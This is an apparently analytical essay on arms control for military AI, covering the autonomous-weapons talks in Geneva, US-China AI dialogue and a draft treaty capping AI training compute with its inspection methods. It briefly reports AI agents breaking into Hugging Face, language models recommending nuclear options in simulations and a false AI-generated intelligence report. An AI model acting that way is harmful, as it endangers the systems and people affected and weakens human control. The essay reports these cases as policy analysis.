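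Inspection is a better explanation, because the chemical weapons ban, which had inspectors, eliminated most of the weapons it covered, while the biological weapons ban, which had none, saw the worst cheating of any modern arms treaty. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Soviet Union might have hidden Biopreparat from inspectors as Syria hid its bombs. Inspection also did not cause the main decisions to disarm. Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty, and Congress ordered the army to start destroying its older chemical weapons in 1985. Inspectors let Washington and Moscow each see that the other was completing the expensive work of destroying its chemical weapons.

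The chemical industry's support made those inspections possible, while drug companies' opposition helped to prevent similar inspections for biological weapons in 2001. The difference was partly technical, because chemical plants handle tonnes of material that inspectors can weigh, whereas a biotechnology company's most valuable secret may fit in a test tube. But the chemical companies could also support the ban because the weapons were not their product and earned them nothing.

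The weapons' limited military value best explains why states agreed to ban them. Nuclear weapons were a stronger deterrent, and trained soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, though the suits slow them down. The 1991 Gulf War showed that the United States could defeat a chemically armed enemy with conventional weapons. That May, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons entirely, even for retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

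The exceptions fit the same explanation. Soviet planners did value biological weapons, as a strategic weapon for use against distant cities, and they cheated on the ban. Assad found gas useful against rebels and civilians who had no masks. Egypt has never joined the chemical convention, and it links its refusal to Israel's nuclear arsenal. But a weapon's value depends partly on what other weapons a government has. Nixon thought biological weapons were worthless partly because he had nuclear bombs, and a government without nuclear bombs could reasonably judge otherwise.

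Like the chemical companies of 1997, the leading AI laboratories earn little from military work. But American generals had stopped planning to win wars with germs or gas well before the bans took effect. They already use AI throughout the military, and China's generals are under orders to adopt it faster.

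## What governments have agreed on military AI

Since 2013, governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets. By November 2026 they had agreed to draft an instrument on such weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Thirty-five countries had also endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI, and the United States and China had reached a few understandings about keeping humans in charge. Most of these agreements concern how armed forces use AI, and none limits how much of it they buy.

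### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons that cause excessive suffering or endanger civilians indiscriminately. Supporters of a ban want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Remotely piloted drones do not count, and neither does software that suggests targets but leaves the decision to an officer. Much of what Project Maven does therefore falls outside the talks on autonomous weapons.

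According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's members held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. They then set up a formal group of government experts. The members make every decision by consensus, so a single government can block one. In 2021 most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

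In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. That November, the convention's members asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations document. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called this a long-winded way of saying that the experts would go on gathering ideas. The experts' chair told the United Nations that they spent 30 days in formal meetings over the next three years. They agreed on a list of elements in September 2026.

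The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and those that target people directly. An ICRC (2026) working paper would let armies use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds argues that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong however good the algorithm becomes, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

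Governments that oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war already apply to them. They also have a military reason to avoid new limits. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack without the link is much harder to stop.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted members to finish a protocol within a year.

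Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of talks on autonomous weapons in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar dispute in 2024, when Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other members restricted observers, and the annual meeting had to go ahead informally.

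The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. This was consistent with its official statement in 2025, which called the expert group "the best forum" for the subject and promised to work there on "shared understandings", which fall well short of a treaty. Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, names Israel as a third opponent of binding rules and puts the number of countries supporting them at around 100. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. Human Rights Watch had listed 40 countries in favour of new law in 2021, so support has grown considerably, although the counts are not strictly comparable.

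Early on 21 November, the delegates reached a compromise under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members chose a weaker verb, which English-language reports give as "elaborate" or "develop".

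Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and another campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger".

Nakamitsu has a point about the wording, since the experts now have to write an instrument, not just list what it might contain. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and the countries that resisted binding rules this time can resist them again. Delay also helps them, because armies are unlikely to give up weapons they have come to rely on by then.

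It is unclear how widely armies already use these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that forces are deploying them in Ukraine. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, attributes such claims to activists and says the weapons have not been widely rolled out. NPR's report says humans remain in control for now, though very remotely.

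### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters of a treaty have a large majority outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted for negotiations on an instrument. The committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons won nearly the same number of votes, 164, in 2023. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against a similar one in 2025.

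These resolutions are not binding, but a majority in the Assembly could open treaty negotiations that no single country could veto. Stop Killer Robots has suggested this route. On the day the Geneva talks ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) also called for taking the issue elsewhere.

Their model is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened the rules on mines without banning them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate ban, which they finished the next year. More than 160 countries joined. They have destroyed over 55 million stored mines, and about forty countries have stopped making them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but legal trade in these mines almost ceased, and even the United States went more than twenty years without producing any.

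A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bar companies in the countries that joined from making the banned weapons, and might also bar them from supplying parts. Banks and pension funds might avoid the producers, as some avoided the makers of cluster bombs.

The comparison with landmines is weak, though, because mines were a cheap and minor product, whereas drones have become central to how armies fight. The landmine ban has also held up poorly where its members feel threatened, and five NATO countries that border Russia have left it since 2025. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 is an even less encouraging precedent. A majority of states negotiated it through the UN General Assembly, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

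Members would also find it hard to check on each other. A drone that needs a pilot's approval today may need only a software update to attack without it, and nobody could see the difference from outside. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone" partly for this reason.

A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would probably slow the spread of autonomous weapons to countries that had little interest in them. That might still be worth having. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs. But the treaty would do little to restrain the armies that spend the most. China might not restrain itself much either. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it as favouring a ban only on using the weapons, which would leave it free to develop and stockpile them.

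### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023 on what they called responsible AI in the military domain. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence. They do not aim at a treaty, and nothing they produce is binding.

The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit on military AI, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, supported a more detailed "blueprint", but China declined. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

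The A Coruña declaration sets out twenty principles. Among other things, signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, favour clear chains of command, and promise to test systems and train their users. They would share information about their national oversight only where consistent with national security. It is hard to see how any of this would have constrained the United States or China had they signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. If he is right, governments may be reluctant to make even a very weak promise that their main rival has not made.

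### From Geneva to Lima

The United States and China have also talked directly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start the talks at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May.

The Geneva meeting went badly. People who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The former officials the newspaper names are all American, so the Chinese delegation might describe the meeting differently. But one would expect this reaction from a government whose rival is restricting its supply of chips.

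In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, a military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, assess the attack and recommend a response, as long as a human made the final decision. The Los Angeles Times overstates the agreement when it describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

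War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal on military affairs, warns that AI used for early warning could report an attack that is not happening. In simulated crises, some language models have recommended nuclear options more readily than others. The journal also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. The Lima statement, which rules out something neither government was known to be planning, would not have prevented any of these problems.

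### The dialogue of 2026

Sullivan advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but says it did not seem very interested. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computer systems.

Xi visited the White House in September. According to the American account, the two governments agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The vaguer Chinese account says that the two countries can continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control".

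Neither account defines what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. This is a realistic worry, since hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

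The next exchange was due by November, and experts thought it would take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Sisson expected no breakthroughs, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it saw the risks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Neither government seems to have published any result from the dialogue itself, such as a definition of an incident or a procedure for reporting one.

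Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in more than one way, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

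If the rule covers any military decision, it prohibits a drone that picks its own target, but if it covers only major operations, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of autonomous drones carry it out. The narrower reading fits American policy better, because American diplomats were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week.

There may be no exact wording of the understanding. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained it, and none of the four points in the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin that day is about AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay with humans. Otherwise, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation even though they are formally in charge. China's army has an incentive to let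 this happen, since Liao says it wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

### Use, development, spread and spending

An agreement on military AI could restrict how armies use it, whether they develop it, who else can get it, or how much they spend on it. Almost everything governments have agreed so far concerns how armies use it.

| Result | Who agreed | Limits on use | Limits on development, spread or spending |
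|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | Humans decide on using nuclear weapons | None |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 countries | Voluntary principles | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China, by Bessent's account | Humans take part in major military action | None |
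| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Members of the CCW | None yet | None yet |

The American chip controls do limit the spread of AI, but they are not an agreement.

A rule on use can still affect an industry indirectly. If armies could not use fully autonomous drones, they would have less reason to buy them, and start-ups specialising in them would be worth less. Such a rule might also have settled half of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could hardly have insisted on using Claude for autonomous weapons that the United States had agreed to ban.

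Nothing agreed by November 2026 is definite enough to have these effects. The Pentagon and its suppliers could comply with Bessent's wording without cancelling any contracts, and might even have to spend more on communication links and trained operators. Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race with China, saying in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

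A strict treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave most military AI unrestricted. Armies use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations, maintain equipment and do office work, and none of these systems selects and attacks a target by itself. So the claim that governments have not yet restricted the economy behind these weapons seems right, and an agreement in Geneva in 2028 would restrict only one group of products. A ban on use might not stop production either. Governments went on making and storing poison gas for decades after the 1925 ban on its use.

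### Whether talking leads to limits

War on the Rocks argues that the American–Chinese arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons, and not as arms control. They have no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of power in AI unchanged. Their purpose is to prevent a war between the two countries that neither intends.

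Some people hope they will also make it easier to agree on limits later. The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban in August. They signed an agreement to avoid incidents at sea in May 1972, in the same week as SALT I.

Perhaps the best example began in Helsinki in 1975, when 35 countries agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. They strengthened the agreement in Stockholm in 1986, and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military activity on its territory, with no right to refuse them. The INF Treaty followed a year later with much more intrusive inspections. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed on limits that led them to destroy tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other heavy weapons.

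It is hard to know how much the early steps contributed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting the hotline and the test ban. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending, which may explain both the Stockholm inspections and the treaties that followed. The Helsinki measures had not led to any cuts in the ten years before he took power. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and that governments can easily drop them. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the successor to the Helsinki measures.

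For AI, the most useful preparation might be domestic. Triolo says that before the incident channel can work, both governments will have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff. Each government would then know much more about what its own companies were doing, and it would need that knowledge to enforce any later limit. But company reports would not cover what the two armies were building themselves.

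The channel also has to work in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

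## Proposed treaties to limit AI development

As of November 2026, no agreement between governments limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. It has fifteen articles and gives precedents for them, many from nuclear law. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they describe the numbers in their draft as guesses that negotiators should revise.

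### What the draft would ban

Members would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the working rules depend on the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Operations in one training run | Rule |
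|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, when retraining an existing model | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations was already low when the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times as many, and 50 to 100 models were over the cap by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models but not retrain them on a large scale. Running them is allowed because many are free to download and nobody could recall them. The rules allow exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine if inspectors supervise the training.

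Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set a low limit on something measurable instead. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### The sixteen-chip threshold

A group of chips would come under the agreement if it had more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with fewer could keep them unregistered. How safe that threshold is depends on how long a cluster just below it would need to reach the training cap:

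time = cap ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves in practice, and half is realistic but optimistic. With 8-bit numbers, the sum is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds

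or two years. With 16-bit numbers it would be four. A cheat would therefore need either a lot of patience or more chips.

The threshold looks less safe against the retraining of existing models. The same sixteen chips would exceed the lower cap on retraining in about ten weeks, and someone who started from a powerful downloaded model might not need to train one from scratch. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to fall, for example to eight chips, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

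### Registering chips and restricting research

Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster above the threshold into declared buildings and send a register of the chips to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would list each chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number, and the member would update it every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors oversaw its destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were.

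This is close to the accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for uranium and plutonium. The deadline seems unrealistic for small clusters, though. In a more detailed timetable, Scher and colleagues themselves allow until the second year to register those near the threshold.

Limits on chips alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. So the draft also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The same rules would cover research into better AI chips and into training a model across many small sites. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

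Nuclear law offers a precedent here too. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. A 1979 case about a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

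To enforce the research rules, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and a handful of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never required such monitoring of physicists, since it could concentrate on uranium and plutonium, one of which is needed for any nuclear bomb.

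### Who would enforce the agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. The NPT also gave special status to five countries. Scher and colleagues are probably right that neither superpower would join on lesser terms.

But the veto weakens the inspections. The draft would require the council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical weapons ban, blocking one takes a three-quarters vote. Either superpower could also block a finding that it had broken the rules, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. The main safeguard is that each superpower would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned.

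Members would normally not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Countries that joined could have chips under supervision, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections.

If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The NPT contains no such permission, and including it here would turn deterrence by sabotage into treaty law. Scher and colleagues base the permission on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but a country that had never joined the treaty would be unlikely to accept that its data centres were lawful targets. The threat is also much more believable against a small country than against the two countries with the most chips, because both have nuclear weapons.

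### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments that distrust each other could verify a limit on AI training. It assumes that a government that cheated would have the resources of a major state and might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors.

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Satellites can spot a large building with heavy power lines, but they are unlikely to show whether the computers inside run AI. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for their main processors. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA, which could serve as a model for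 inspecting its chip plants.

Older chips are harder to trace. Officials would have to compare owners' declarations with sales records and electricity use. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and few of those would be honestly recorded.

At each declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras and seals so that nobody could remove chips between visits. They would also have to find out what the chips were doing. The operator would keep a record of every job. Inspectors would rerun small parts of some jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted and check whether the results matched.

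The next step resembles the calculation for missing plutonium. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for thirty days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 7 million of them. The other 200,000 would be enough for about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is below the cap, but a second month with the same gap would bring the total above it. Honest operators would have gaps too, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare 10²⁵ operations for a run that used 50% more.

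Some governments would refuse to show their code but might accept limits on the cables connecting their chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out little more than text. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. The chips could then run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run. These limits would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and a new training method might work despite them.

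Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find whatever operators had not declared. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet germ-weapons programme from defectors. The draft would offer asylum to people who report secret AI projects, and to their families. The IAEA's rules give informants no comparable protection.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop and introduce.

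| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor or restrict each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

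"High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of the ratings, for which they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 2001.

The verification methods that governments could use soonest mostly require letting foreigners into data centres or telling them where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because access can make up for missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives less reason for hope, because rivals usually refuse access.

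### Cheaper and more scattered training

Better algorithms would gradually undermine a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the ban on research failed and this continued for three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen H100s could train it in 27 days instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

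A violator could stay under the registration threshold by distributing training across many sites. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s would cost about $50 million and could reach the cap in a week if they worked together without losing speed. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, even in separate buildings, but someone would still have to discover that they were connected. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could safely ignore data centres with even a few hundred chips.

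The two problems make each other worse, because a model that needs less computing power is also easier to train in scattered pieces. This is why the draft restricts research, although Scher and colleagues say they dislike doing so.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand apart

*The Manhattan Trap* relies on inspectors recognising a superintelligence project by the size of its data centres. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this is a claim about distinguishability, and it is only partly right. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice a site with 100,000 chips, and inspectors might be able to tell training from everyday use by the amount of data moving between the chips.

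But the purpose of the training would still be unclear, since companies and armed forces use the same models. Many leading laboratories also say they want to build AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task, so their next commercial model may itself be a step towards superintelligence, and inspectors would have no separate project to look for.

The draft bans all training above the cap, whatever its purpose, unless the technical body makes an exception. The Baruch Plan dealt with nuclear plants in much the same way. Such a ban makes violations easier to prove, but it also prevents the training of civilian models that might have been harmless and useful.

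The integration of AI into civilian and military systems is a bigger obstacle to inspection. The largest training runs take place at a small number of specialised sites, as uranium enrichment does, so inspectors could check them without seeing much else. Finished models, however, run almost everywhere, and an inspector who examined all their uses could learn about a country's banks, hospitals and military planning. The draft would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, which might make the agreement acceptable to armed forces, but a government that wanted to cheat could then try to hide violations at those sites.

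A limit on the largest training runs therefore seems possible to verify for now, while a limit on how armies use finished models looks much harder to verify. Even the training limit depends on an assumption that may be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 could not do much to bring superintelligence closer, but AI systems have since taken over much more of the research at AI companies. If running a model can speed up the development of its successor, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them.

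### How a country could leave

The draft agreement has no end date. A member could withdraw after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT. But before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT, in which it kept its nuclear plants.

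An American or Chinese government that had decided to leave the treaty would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's data centres. Each government would then have to trust its rival with much of its economy.

Finke recommends a shorter commitment, in which NATO's members and China would agree to a five-year cap while a new organisation works out the conditions for safe further development. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

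Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice, so that members could be free of the cap before a country outside the agreement overtook them. Such a country might obtain enough chips to train a model at the cap and begin to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre, about the size that leading companies now want, should take twelve months to build, but one company finished a smaller frontier facility in about four. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to leave.

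A short notice period also helps a member that wants to break out. Both designs leave the chips in place, and 100,000 H100s could perform a hundred times the capped number of operations in about twelve days. By comparison, a navy that broke the Washington treaty needed about three years to build a battleship. Scher and colleagues think that scrapping the chips and the factories could make breakout take a decade or more, but are not convinced that this would justify losing the services existing AI provides.

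An end date would also affect how companies behave during the agreement. Finke warns that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the time preparing for a burst of training. They would also have reason to formally meet the conditions for lifting it, even if AI had not become safer. The shipbuilders who sent William Shearer to Geneva in 1927 had similar reasons to interfere in a negotiation. Opponents of AI could cheat too, for example by causing accidents to keep the restrictions in force.

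### A joint project, or a narrower agreement

Some proposals go further and would have governments develop frontier AI together in a single project under international supervision. Scher and colleagues mention this as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. The project would resemble the international authority in the Baruch Plan. Finke sees an advantage in that companies could no longer cite their competitors' speed as a reason to hurry. But the project would need cooperation that is perhaps unprecedented, and it might become powerful relative to any single member. If the restrictions could end only once a particular country joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

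Governments could also agree only to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, while continuing to compete with each other. The nonproliferation part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy takes this approach. Scher and colleagues recommend some similar measures as early steps, including better protection against theft. They also suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for publicly downloadable models that might help someone make biological weapons.

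A narrower agreement would be much easier to check. Many smugglers could not defeat location-tracking software on a chip, though a government probably could. Neither superpower would have to open its military data centres, and each would be safer if the other complied. Coe and Vaynman see the NPT as a bargain of this kind. But the agreement would do nothing to stop a government or a large company from losing control of its own system, the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues.

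### What would happen to military spending

None of these designs limits military budgets or bans autonomous weapons.

| Design | Military AI spending | Who would keep a lead | Where the money could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | No limit | Owners of the best existing models | Running existing models, specialised AI |
| Finke's five-year cap | No limit | The same, until the cap rises | The same, and preparing for the end of the cap |
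| Joint international project | No limit | The project's members | The project, and whatever it permits |
| Agreement against terrorists only | No limit | The United States and China | Almost anything |

Under the draft agreement, an army could keep using any model a company had trained before the agreement began, and could buy as many drones as it liked. Money that would have paid for better general-purpose models would probably go into new military uses for the old ones, much as navies moved from battleships to cruisers after 1922. Spending might even rise for a while if generals looked for other ways to gain an advantage.

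The agreement would hurt private investors more than the armed forces, because investors pay for most frontier training. If better models became illegal, companies could still sell access to their existing ones, but investment would probably fall, and the remaining companies could come to depend more on military customers. A treaty against superintelligence might therefore make part of the AI industry more military.

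Compensation could reduce this risk. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, much as the American government paid off its cancelled war contracts in 1945. But the factories of 1945 also had civilian customers waiting. The draft encourages civilian AI in fields such as medicine and climate modelling but does not provide buyers for it.

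Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI. It might preserve some of that lead at first, since American companies could keep their best models and nobody could train better ones. Countries without strong models would have no legal way to catch up and would have to rely on American or Chinese systems while the agreement lasted.

### Support and opposition in 2026

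In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported going ahead. Finke thinks that most people in the United States and Britain might support limits on AI, but there is little evidence from other countries.

Some people building frontier AI also want to slow down. Finke recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed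 outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Evaluators could help verify a treaty later, but they do not limit what either company may train. A slower pace is also compatible with the military superiority that Amodei, in 2024, wanted democracies to have.

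Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development, and later in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The draft agreement could not begin without the United States, which would be one of the two founding members of its council. In Congress, the bill closest to the draft is probably Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from which Scher and colleagues adapted their definition of AI. Protecting whistleblowers would help inspectors, but it would not by itself restrict AI development.

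Scher and colleagues expect governments to approach a full agreement in stages, if they do so at all. The United States and China might start with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 is one such step. Later they would warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential annual lists of their most important AI systems, along with the locations and capacities of the data centres. Binding limits would come only after that. The two governments have not yet announced anything that goes as far as exchanging such lists.
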